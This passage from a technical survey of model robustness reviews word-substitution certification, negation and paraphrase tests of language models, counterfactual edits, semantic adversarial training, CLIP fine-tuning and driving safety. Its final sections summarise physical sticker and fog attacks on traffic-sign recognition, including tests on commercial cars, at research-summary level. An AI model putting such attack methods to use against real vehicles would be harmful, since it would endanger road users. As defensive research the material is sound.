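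| With randomly substituted words added | 35% | 71% |
| With range calculations | 75% | 75% |

The ranges widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too wide to use with BERT. The paper's own method certifies 76.5% of film reviews. SAFER, which the paper also tests, links many unrelated words in its substitution lists, and its accuracy on unaltered text falls from 96% to 82% as engineers tune it for more robustness.

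### Negation, mixed feelings and sarcasm

Even a perfect list of synonyms would not test whether a model understands "not". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska therefore propose to define robustness by linguistic rules. A rule turns a text s into a set S′ of new texts, all of which an oracle must accept as suitable for the task. For example, a negation rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good" and "a bad film". With p for the model's performance on the task and p′ for its performance on the new texts, the model is semantically robust to the rule at s if

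average of p′ over S′ ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small permitted loss. The correct answer for a new text may differ from the original one. A model that calls "a bad film" positive therefore counts as wrong, so the definition covers excessive invariance as well as excessive sensitivity.

The tests use templates with slots for words such as "horror", "very" and "boring", and each template has a fixed label. A negation template produces "This horror movie is not very boring", labelled positive. In a mixed-sentiment template, the reviewer praises an actor and then condemns the film, and in a sarcasm template, the reviewer invites the reader to throw the film into the ocean. Some labels are debatable. For example, "not extremely bad" is labelled positive, but many people would call it lukewarm.

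La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained networks of four designs, each with about 40,000 weights, on short film reviews. The networks correctly classified about 90% of ordinary test reviews but only 40–48% of the negation templates, where guessing would give 50%. They did little better on mixed sentiment (47–55%) and sarcasm (47–56%).

A further comparison includes networks trained to be robust within an l-infinity ball around each embedding. The table shows accuracy on the templates for two sizes of ball.

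| Test and type of network | Ordinary training | Ball of 0.001 | Ball of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3% | 38.5% | 42.5% |
| Negation, convolutional | 37.5% | 49.5% | 47.2% |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| Mixed sentiment, convolutional | 47.6% | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| Sarcasm, convolutional | 48.0% | 63.5% | 16.5% |

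Robust training did not enable these networks to handle negation. The evidence that it harmed their performance is less consistent. It lowered the fully connected networks' accuracy on mixed sentiment by at least 18 points, but it raised the convolutional networks' accuracy on negation, though only to chance level. The 63.5% for sarcasm is an average over 20 networks, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

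BERT did much better, even though it had no robust training. Its accuracy was 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its pre-training on large amounts of text explains this. Adding examples of negation to the training data of small networks helped less. It raised their accuracy on unseen negations from 49% to 55% but lowered it on ordinary reviews from 90% to 88%.

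### In defence of substitution tests

Substitution tests can be defended on the grounds that they were never meant to test sarcasm. A spam filter that fails when the sender writes "movies" instead of "films" has a fault even if it handles irony well, and spammers do search for such wording. Substitutes can also be listed, unlike all the ways of being sarcastic, and the list defines the perturbation set exactly, which makes proofs of robustness possible.

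The defender can add that a model that misreads negation lacks an ability, and that it is useful to distinguish this from a lack of robustness. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska partly agree, since they say that a model that generalised well across language would automatically be robust to their rules. They also treat word substitution as one of many possible rules. However, their average would hide the rare failures that a substitution attack is designed to find.

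The objection that synonym lists contain bad synonyms is harder to answer, because a proof over a list that contains "urge" requires the model to give the same output even when a substitution changes the meaning. Better lists would help, but someone has to check them.

### Paraphrases and large language models

Large language models are trained on so much text that a synonym or a simple "not" rarely causes errors. Researchers now more often reword a whole question and check whether the answer changes.

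Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave paraphrased questions to 13 models from 2022 to 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Automatic checks removed paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or did not ask for exactly the same information. The models answered without random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording.

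Rewording questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points, but many verdicts on individual questions changed and cancelled out. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% with the original wording and 73.7% on average across wordings. Yet for 21% of the questions, at least two wordings led to different verdicts (correct, incorrect or not attempted). Qwen 3 1.7B, a much smaller model, was as accurate on the original wording as by majority vote across wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of questions. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the inconsistency.

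Some of these conflicts may come from bad paraphrases. Human checkers agreed that 92–98% of about 1,250 question pairs had exactly the same meaning. If 5% of paraphrases changed the question and each question had five paraphrases, about 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions, but exact conflict rates below about 20% deserve some caution.

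The gap between average and worst case is as wide for paraphrased questions as it was for rotated pictures. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 247 questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. A single paraphrase of each question made it fail on 84 of them (34%), while at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 182 (74%).

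More recent models do not all behave alike. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It compared the effects of paraphrases with those of changes to characters and spacing, such as typos and extra spaces. The figures are the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, averaged over the benchmarks.

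| Model | Paraphrases | Typos, spacing and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 points | 9.4 points |

For all three, barely noticeable changes hurt performance more than rewording the whole question. But another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions clearer. Answers can also change without a drop in accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that four vision-language systems for pathology changed 8–23% of their answers under paraphrase, with no detectable change in accuracy.

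### Small edits that change the answer

To detect excessive invariance, which consistency tests cannot do, researchers make the smallest edit to a problem that changes its correct answer. These edited texts are called counterfactuals, and engineers can also add them to training data.

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 doctoral students edit 279 hard competition problems in two ways. Both edits change the answer. The original method still works after a simple edit but not after a hard one.

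In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and ten of them are consecutive, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard edit, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third, and therefore between them. There are ten choices for the middle seat and two orders for the neighbours, out of 720 ordered selections, so the answer is 20/720 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

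| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far better at mathematics. The simple edits also changed the answers but hardly affected the strongest models' scores, so even then those models were not simply repeating memorised answers. The hard edits require harder mathematics, which accounts for part of the drop. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of two models and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods.

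Edits that make a problem easier avoid this confusion. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no puzzle to explain.

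Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on versions edited to remove the trick. One hundred people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the edited versions. About nine in ten of the models' errors on the edited versions came from looking for the missing trick. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version.

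This is strong evidence of excessive invariance in recent models, but it has two limits. The models answered without extended reasoning, and might have noticed the edit if they had used it. A question that ends "How is this possible?" also suggests a puzzle, so it is reasonable to look for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop, so the fault is weaker in some current models than in others.

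In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 edited versions. Models released between October 2024 and May 2025 were nearly perfect on the original puzzles but did worse than people on the edited ones.

Writing minimal edits that change a question's correct answer takes skill, and models are not yet a reliable substitute for experts. *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models tried to edit medical questions in this way. Only 25% of the 900 edits were valid, and most of the others left the correct answer unchanged.

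### Both failures in the same model

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) tested the same language models for both failures, being fooled by changes that keep the label and missing changes that alter it. Testing both together is necessary to show whether fixing one causes the other. On two tasks that involve comparing the meanings of sentences, adversarial training against changes that keep the label could make models more likely to miss changes that alter it. Tramèr's group found the same tradeoff with digits. Chen, Ji and Evans propose training on both kinds of example.

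*Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) tests newer models on logic problems with both kinds of edit. It translates each problem into symbols, changes one operator, such as "or" to "and", and uses a solver to check whether the correct answer has changed. A language model then rewrites the sentence to match. Even when the answer stays the same, the edited sentence has a new meaning, so these edits are not paraphrases. The table gives the change in accuracy on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, for models released in 2024 and 2025.

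| Model | Edit keeps the answer | Edit changes the answer | Old answer given after a changing edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.6 points | −23.3 points | 27.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | +2.4 points | −29.3 points | 30.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | +5.3 points | −21.3 points | 42.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.1 points | −22.7 points | 15.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 points | −4.7 points | 23.2% |

These models' average accuracy held up well when edits kept the answer and poorly when edits changed it. Excessive invariance explains only part of the difference. FOLIO has three possible answers, so a model that picks a wrong one at random will pick the old answer half the time. Qwen 3 4B rarely repeated the old answer, and Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the edited problems were just harder for it. On a second set of problems, about the order of objects, Qwen's accuracy barely changed under either kind of edit,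 while Gemma 3 27B lost 13 points when the answer changed.

Gemma 3 27B's overall accuracy rose by less than a percentage point after one edit that left the correct answer unchanged, but this average hid changes on individual problems. The model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16% of the FOLIO problems that had such an edit.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) pairs the two tests in a simpler way, in 11 languages. It measures how often a model still gives the old answer after one number in a mathematics problem is changed, and how often the model is still right after the problem is paraphrased. Neither this study nor the one by Thatikonda and colleagues searches for the edit that does the most damage, so they measure excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity but not adversarial robustness.

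## Training a model for both kinds of robustness

In adversarial training, engineers can replace the norm ball with a set of other perturbations, such as added snow or rotations, or train against several perturbation sets at once. Most of these methods come from work on images, where a program can alter whole scenes and individual pixels with equal ease.

### Training against learned snow

In model-based robust training, a neural network learns from examples how snow changes a photograph, and the classifier then trains against the worst version of that change. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents this approach, which works as follows:

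1. Collect pictures taken in clear weather and pictures taken in snow.
2. Train an image-to-image network G that turns a clear picture x into a snowy one, G(x, δ). The numbers in δ control how the snow looks.
3. Freeze G. For each training picture, look for the δ that raises the classifier's loss most, by following the gradient or by trying several values at random.
4. Update the classifier on the resulting picture, keeping the original label.

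The classifier's weights θ therefore minimise

E [ max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

This objective replaces x plus noise in ordinary adversarial training with G(x, δ). Robey applies it to traffic signs from CURE-TSR, which includes signs in snow and other difficult conditions. Learning G adds a training stage before the classifier is trained, so Robey also tests whether a model of variation learned on one data set can be reused on another.

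The classifier learns to handle only the snow that G can generate. Searching for the worst δ can also exploit G's mistakes. If some value of δ covers the sign completely, the search will tend to find that value, and the classifier will learn to give a confident answer to an image that nobody could read.

### Searching for the worst change or picking one at random

Training a classifier on random changes to images, such as added snow, might work as well as training it on the worst-case changes. *Adversarial Training with Natural Transformation* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on images of faces, cats and cars. Its method, NaTra, uses StyleGAN, an image generator that produces a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. An added network finds the code for a real photograph. Moving the code in certain directions turns the head or changes the lighting,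 and NaTra searches along these directions for versions that the classifier gets wrong. The alternative adds random noise to the code.

On seven classification tasks, such as detecting a smile or identifying a person, training with random changes raised average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point over ordinary training, and NaTra raised it by 1.8 points. NaTra did better than random changes on six of the tasks, but was less accurate at classifying age (80.2% versus 81.8%).

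The search itself may not explain the difference. NaTra also adjusts the size of the change to each picture and softens the training labels to match. Without this adjustment, its average lead over random changes shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.1. The reported figures also measure accuracy on ordinary test pictures, while the main reason to train on worst cases is to do better on them. Adversarial training on pixel noise, which Wang and colleagues included for comparison, left accuracy on these tasks almost unchanged.

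### Chaining attacks and choosing their order

A photograph can be tilted, badly lit and noisy at once. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung et al., 2021) trains models on images altered by a sequence of attacks on hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, plus l-infinity noise of up to 8/255. Each semantic attack has one parameter, such as the angle of rotation, which PGD adjusts within a fixed range.

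The order of the attacks affects the result. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.2 gives 1.1, which the program cuts to 1, and a contrast factor of 0.7 then reduces it to 0.70. Applying the contrast factor first gives 0.63, and adding 0.2 then gives 0.83.

Six attacks can run in 720 possible orders, so generalised adversarial training learns the order instead of trying them all. It keeps a square table with a row for each position in the chain and a column for each attack. The entries start as fractions, and every row and column adds up to 1. Training multiplies each entry by a factor that grows with the entry's effect on the loss, then rescales the rows and columns until they add up to 1 again. With two attacks, all four entries might start at 0.5. If the multiplication changes the first row to 0.6 and 0.3 and the second to 0.3 and 0.6, rescaling gives 0.67 and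 0.33, then 0.33 and 0.67, which puts more weight on running the first attack first.

The classifier trains on the finished pictures with a loss borrowed from TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ in S(x) of D(f(x′), f(x))

The first term rewards the right answer on the original picture. D measures how much the classifier's output differs between the original and attacked pictures, and β sets the weight of that difference.

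The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for networks of the same architecture. "Semantic" means all five semantic attacks, and "full" adds noise. In both cases, the attacker chooses the order of the attacks.

| Training | Unaltered | Semantic | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 34.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES, noise only | 84.9% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Generalised, from scratch | 84.6% | 60.8% | 37.1% |
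| Generalised, starting from the TRADES network | 84.7% | 64.0% | 45.5% |

Training on noise alone cut accuracy under semantic attack to a third of the ordinary network's. Generalised training reversed this drop, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures compared with TRADES. The full attack always includes colour changes and rotation, though, so these figures don't show how much resistance to noise alone the network lost. The semantic scores may also be too high, because the attack uses gradients to search for the rotation angle, and Engstrom and colleagues found that such searches often get stuck.

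### Joint training against specialised training

In *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) measured more directly what a network loses when it is trained for both kinds of robustness. They trained one architecture with the TRADES loss and changed only the attack in its second term. Tramèr and Boneh had limited rotation and noise jointly, so that more of one meant less of the other. Rowe and colleagues let the attacker use the full amount of each, with rotations of up to 30 degrees, shifts of up to three pixels in each direction and noise of up to about 8/255.

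In the table, "worse of the two" training applies either noise or rotation to each picture, whichever does more damage. "Mixed" training picks at random among noise, rotation, and rotation followed by noise. Rotation includes shifts. The last column gives the training time on one graphics processor.

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Noise | Rotation | Rotation, then noise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
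| Ordinary | 93.7% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Noise | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 3.5% | 35 |
| Rotation | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 21 |
| Worse of the two | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 14.3% | 50 |
| Rotation, then noise | 82.8% | 39.8% | 68.0% | 19.4% | 47 |
| Mixed | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 35.3% | 30 |

Mixed training gave the best joint model, but specialised networks were more accurate by 3.6 points under noise and 6.0 points under rotation. The joint model was the most accurate only when the attacker combined noise and rotation. Even then, it was less than half as accurate as under rotation alone, although people can hardly see the added noise.

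Oddly, training directly on the combined attack gave much worse results against that attack than mixed training did, and took 50% longer. Rowe and colleagues found that the mixed network's outputs changed least as the rotation grew, but this does little to explain the advantage. The 35.3% is also an upper bound, because the attack picks the most damaging of 300 rotations and shifts before it adds noise, and a different rotation might do more damage once the noise is added.

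They also proved that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against the combined attack in the artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones. To resist noise, the classifier has to rely on the strong feature. Because the attacker can move that feature, the classifier has to give equal weight to every position the feature might reach. The other positions in that range hold weak features, which noise can reverse. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the strong one can reach 1,250 positions, and each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 in the direction of the label. After the attack, the strong feature adds 1 to the total, and the 1,249 weak features together subtract about 25 on average. The total has a standard deviation of about 35, so the classifier is right about a quarter of the time.

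The proof assumes that the strong feature can reach 12.5% of all positions, but shifts of up to three pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture reach only about 5%. The result also doesn't extend to deep networks.

### Weighting the losses

Joint training also has to settle how much each kind of robustness should count. With equal weights, the strongest attack produces the largest loss and can dominate training. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, adjust the weights as training goes on. They use four losses: L₀ on unaltered pictures, L₁ under pixel noise, L₂ under local warping, which moves pixels slightly in different directions, and L₃ under changes to the whole picture such as rotation, shifting and scaling. At every update, a small optimisation problem chooses the weights α₀ to α₃:

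minimise Σ over i, j of E [ (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)² ]

subject to α₁E[L₁] + α₂E[L₂] + α₃E[L₃] = r, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1

The first line makes the weighted losses as equal as possible. Suppose the four losses are steady at 0.5, 2, 1 and 1, and r is 0.67. The weights are then about 0.44, 0.11, 0.22 and 0.22, and every weighted loss is about 0.22. The noise loss is four times the loss on unaltered pictures, so it gets a quarter of the weight. Engineers choose r, and a higher value shifts weight from unaltered pictures to attacked ones. The main drawback is the computation needed to run three attacks for every picture, which training with equal weights also requires.

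A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Sun and colleagues trained models with several values of r and traced an approximate curve of Pareto optimal models. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over several strengths of each attack.

| Training | Noise | Local warping | Rotation, shifting and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
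| Noise only | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Warping and rotation combined | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| Largest of the losses | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| Equal weights | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
| Pareto | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Training on noise greatly improved resistance to local warping but cut resistance to rotation by two-thirds. Whether spatial robustness conflicts with resistance to noise therefore depends on the kind of spatial change. Sun and colleagues found the same split on MNIST and on Caltech-256, a collection of larger photographs. They link it to which parts of a picture affect each network's answer. After training on noise or warping, these parts are concentrated on the outlines of objects, while after training on rotation they are spread over the picture.

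Pareto training beat equal weights by less than two points on each measure. The choice mattered more when Sun and colleagues doubled the noise limit in training to 16/255. Equal weights then gave 56.4% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and Pareto training with r = 4.0 gave 71.7%. The Pareto network was also 8.3 points more accurate under rotation, and at most 1.4 points less accurate under noise and warping. A bad choice of weights can evidently make a network less accurate than it could be. But even the best Pareto model in the table was 18.6 points less accurate under noise than the noise specialist.

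### Fine-tuning CLIP with better text

For CLIP, two methods from 2026 keep the usual pixel attack and change the text that the model learns to match. TeCoA uses one short sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, found that attacks on such a sentence often fail against a fuller description. In a test on six kinds of animal, every attacked picture became less similar to the short sentence, but only 64.8% became less similar to descriptions written by a language model. Their method, SAFT, therefore attacks several descriptions at once:

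1. Ask a language model what each class looks like.
2. Rank the descriptions by their similarity to the class name, according to CLIP, and keep the top five. This is meant to remove invented details, such as wings on a dog.
3. Alter the picture by up to 1/255 to lower its average similarity to the five descriptions.
4. Update the image encoder to raise that average again.

SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that uses the text to keep the model's attention on the right part of the picture. After fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, SAFT averaged 35.4% accuracy on 15 other data sets under a PGD attack, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR. SAFT took 40% longer for each pass through the data and needed 83% more memory.

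The improvement depends heavily on the settings. On the four data sets where Zhang and colleagues varied the number of descriptions, using five descriptions gave 53.2% accuracy under attack, but using four gave 45.4%, below TGA-ZSR's 47.1%. Five of the ten settings they tried did worse than TGA-ZSR. Published results for TGA-ZSR also disagree. Under AutoAttack, Zhang and colleagues measured 28.9% for TGA-ZSR and 30.1% for SAFT, but Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, fine-tuned a TGA-ZSR model on ImageNet and measured less than 0.1%. A collapse like that usually means the defence had only hidden its gradients. Because SAFT uses the same underlying loss, other researchers should repeat its AutoAttack test.

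Xing and colleagues' own method, AdvFLYP, trains CLIP much as it was first trained, using a million pictures from the internet with their original text. In each batch of 256, the attack alters all the pictures together so that they match their own texts less well and the other texts better. The image encoder then learns to match the attacked pictures to their own texts, while the text encoder stays fixed. Two further terms in the loss keep the image encoder's outputs on attacked pictures close to its outputs on unaltered ones and to those of the original CLIP. Across 14 data sets, AdvFLYP's average accuracy was 37.7% under AutoAttack at 1/255 and 55.8% on unaltered pictures, compared with 32.2% and 51.4% for TeCoA and 0.05% and 62.0% for the original CLIP.

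### Natural variation in the 2026 tests

Both papers test natural variation, but SAFT's test is narrow. It uses only hand-drawn sketches and the artworks of ImageNet-R, and compares SAFT only with TGA-ZSR. SAFT was more accurate on both, scoring 52.9% on ImageNet-R against TGA-ZSR's 46.7%. In Xing and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP of the same size scored 65.1% on ImageNet-R, so SAFT probably lost a good deal of accuracy, although the two groups may have worded the class names differently.

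Xing and colleagues used four natural variants of ImageNet and included the original CLIP in the comparison. PMG-AFT is an earlier method that trains on labelled ImageNet pictures while keeping the model's outputs close to CLIP's. These figures are all for pictures that had not been attacked.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.8% | 29.7% | 33.3% | 65.1% | 39.5% |
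| PMG-AFT | 61.7% | 12.3% | 21.5% | 59.9% | 36.9% |
| AdvFLYP | 52.4% | 13.3% | 22.4% | 60.4% | 37.1% |

AdvFLYP lost 10% of CLIP's average accuracy on the 14 ordinary data sets, but 33% on ObjectNet and 55% on ImageNet-A. The 2026 audit of CLIP models had found a similar weakness in versions made with FARE and TeCoA, and one suspected cause was overfitting to ImageNet. AdvFLYP never trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures, yet it scored only about one point higher than PMG-AFT on the hardest variants. Overfitting to ImageNet therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on a million noisy web pictures might also lower accuracy, and fine-tuning a version on them without attacks would show by how much.

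Both papers' evidence on semantic robustness is limited to average accuracy on unusual pictures. Neither paper tests changes in weather or searches for the worst rotation or lighting.

### More data, larger models and generated images

Some training choices raise a model's accuracy under pixel noise but lower it under semantic change, or the reverse. These choices move the model along the existing trade-off between the two, whereas a change that raises both shifts the trade-off.

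Two of Xing and colleagues' experiments with AdvFLYP measured accuracy on unaltered pictures in place of semantic robustness. Larger batches made the model more accurate on these pictures but less robust to adversarial attacks. More web pictures steadily improved both, but Xing and colleagues did not repeat this test on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, where the method does worst.

More varied pictures don't always have this effect. Zhang and colleagues trained SAFT for ten passes through Tiny-ImageNet and, separately, for one pass through the full ImageNet, which took roughly the same number of training steps. Across the 14 test sets shared by both experiments, switching to ImageNet raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 55.9% to 63.0% but lowered accuracy under attack from 36.2% to 31.7%. The ImageNet pictures were more varied, but the model saw each one under attack only once, rather than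 ten times.

ΔCLIP, a 2025 model trained from the start on adversarially perturbed internet images, is the strongest evidence that scale can improve the trade-off between semantic and adversarial robustness. It resisted adversarial noise and still roughly matched an ordinary model on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. But it is larger than that model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of data.

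There is little evidence about the effect of model size alone. Kamath and colleagues improved resistance to both noise and rotation by replacing VGG-16 with ResNet-18, but those networks differ in design as well as size, and both are small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues tried SAFT on a larger CLIP model and reported large gains. However, three of the accuracies they report under attack match the unattacked accuracies to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error and makes the average unreliable.

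Training on generated pictures has improved robustness to noise, as in the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, but that model's scores there don't cover rotation, weather or new backgrounds. Extra pictures of the usual kind add more examples of what is already in the training data. A generator that can also produce rare scenes might improve semantic robustness as well. NaTra's small gains came from varying existing photographs one attribute at a time, on a far smaller scale, so they provide little evidence of how well this would work.

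## What autonomous driving requires

Most of the variation in a car's camera images is semantic. As the car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows larger, the light shifts and a branch may cover one corner, but the car still has to stop. The car therefore needs semantic robustness on every trip and adversarial robustness only when somebody attacks it.

Rare natural conditions can also expose weak points that nobody was looking for. If some arrangement of cones and headlights causes an error in a car's software once every 100,000 kilometres, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day will meet it about eight times a day. Every car that runs the same software is likely to make the same error.

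### What an attacker can change

To alter individual pixels, an attacker would need access to the car's electronics between the camera and the computer. Someone with that much access could probably do more harm by sending false commands to the brakes. Changing the scene is much easier, for example by putting a sticker on a sign or a printed pattern on a vehicle.

A printed pattern meant to fool the software has to work from many distances. If a camera spreads 1,000 pixels over a 50-degree view, a sign 75 centimetres wide covers about 17 pixels at 50 metres and 86 at 10 metres. Fine detail that works close up is too small for the camera to resolve from further away. The pattern also has to survive printing, shadows and changes of angle.

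A sticker can turn white pixels black, so training against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel gives no guarantee against it. A person can describe the change in terms of content, as a sticker added to a stop sign, and the sign's meaning stays the same. Resisting sticker attacks is therefore a form of worst-case semantic robustness.

Early experiments attacked driving systems through signs and weather. *Rogue Signs* (2018) altered harmless signs and logos so that a recognition system read them as traffic signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving conditions. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) generated natural-looking fog to disturb a model that predicts the steering angle.

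### From a misread image to a collision

Dreossi and colleagues argue that a misread image matters only if it leads the whole vehicle to break a safety requirement. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake. A camera takes pictures, a neural network decides whether each one shows a car, and a controller brakes if necessary. The requirement is

distance between the vehicle and the obstacle ≥ 2 metres, at every time from 0 to T

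Nobody can check every picture the camera might take, because there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels. The method first narrows the search:

1. Simulate the braking system with a network that is always right, and record the situations in which the vehicle meets the requirement.
2. Repeat the simulation with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the situations that are safe in step 1 and unsafe in step 2. Only in this "region of uncertainty" can misread images make the difference.
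4. Generate pictures from that region, varying the brightness and the position of the other car, and collect those that the real network misreads.
5. Put each misreading back into the simulation and check whether the vehicle breaks the requirement.

Suppose the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, with no delay. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so it has to start braking at least 27 metres from a stationary obstacle.

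| Situation | Network always right | Network always wrong | Can a misread image matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car, visible from 60 metres | Stops in time | Collides | Yes |
| Car 60 metres ahead, pulling away | Safe | Safe | No |
| Car that appears 15 metres ahead | Collides | Collides | Not for meeting the requirement |

Even in the first situation, many errors are harmless. If the camera takes ten pictures a second, the vehicle moves two metres between pictures. The network could miss the stationary car in all 16 pictures from 60 metres to 30 metres and recognise it at 28 metres, and the vehicle would still stop three metres short. If the network also missed the car at 28 metres, the vehicle would stop only one metre short and break the requirement.

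Dreossi and colleagues found both harmless and potentially dangerous errors in Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. One misclassified image showed a car too far away to be a hazard. Another showed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to cause a violation.

On this account, the system doesn't need pixel-level robustness if it misreads images only outside the region of uncertainty, or if it recovers from those errors in time. Engineers can then use a car's limited computing power to address the errors that remain. But an attacker's sticker stays on the sign and may cause the same error in frame after frame, so a test has to cover the car's whole approach to the sign.

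The conclusion also depends on the requirement. Unnecessary braking never brings the vehicle closer to an obstacle ahead, so a car that brakes sharply for shadows would meet the requirement even if a truck hit it from behind.

Retraining may not remove dangerous errors, even after they have been found. In a driving simulator, Dreossi and colleagues connected the emergency brake to a small network that detects cows on the road. They searched for positions, angles and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision, and retrained the network with pictures it had misclassified. The retrained network had about 92% accuracy on its validation pictures, but the vehicle still hit the obstacle when the obstacle was in an adversarial position.

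The vehicle hit the obstacle at a lower speed because the network detected it earlier. With the figures in the example above, a vehicle that starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle hits it at 15.5 metres per second, and one that starts at 15 metres hits it at 12.6. A pass-or-fail requirement doesn't measure that improvement, because the vehicle hits the obstacle in both cases.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

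Most attacks on sign recognition were designed and tested on research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests three of them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. The attacks use stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25-mph speed-limit sign from the car. The researchers could not see the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against two public detection networks and tested whether the stickers also fooled the cars.

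Not every car reads both signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations in all. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two combinations, both with the stop sign and the same car, hid the sign in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is one reason for the low rate. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

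chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

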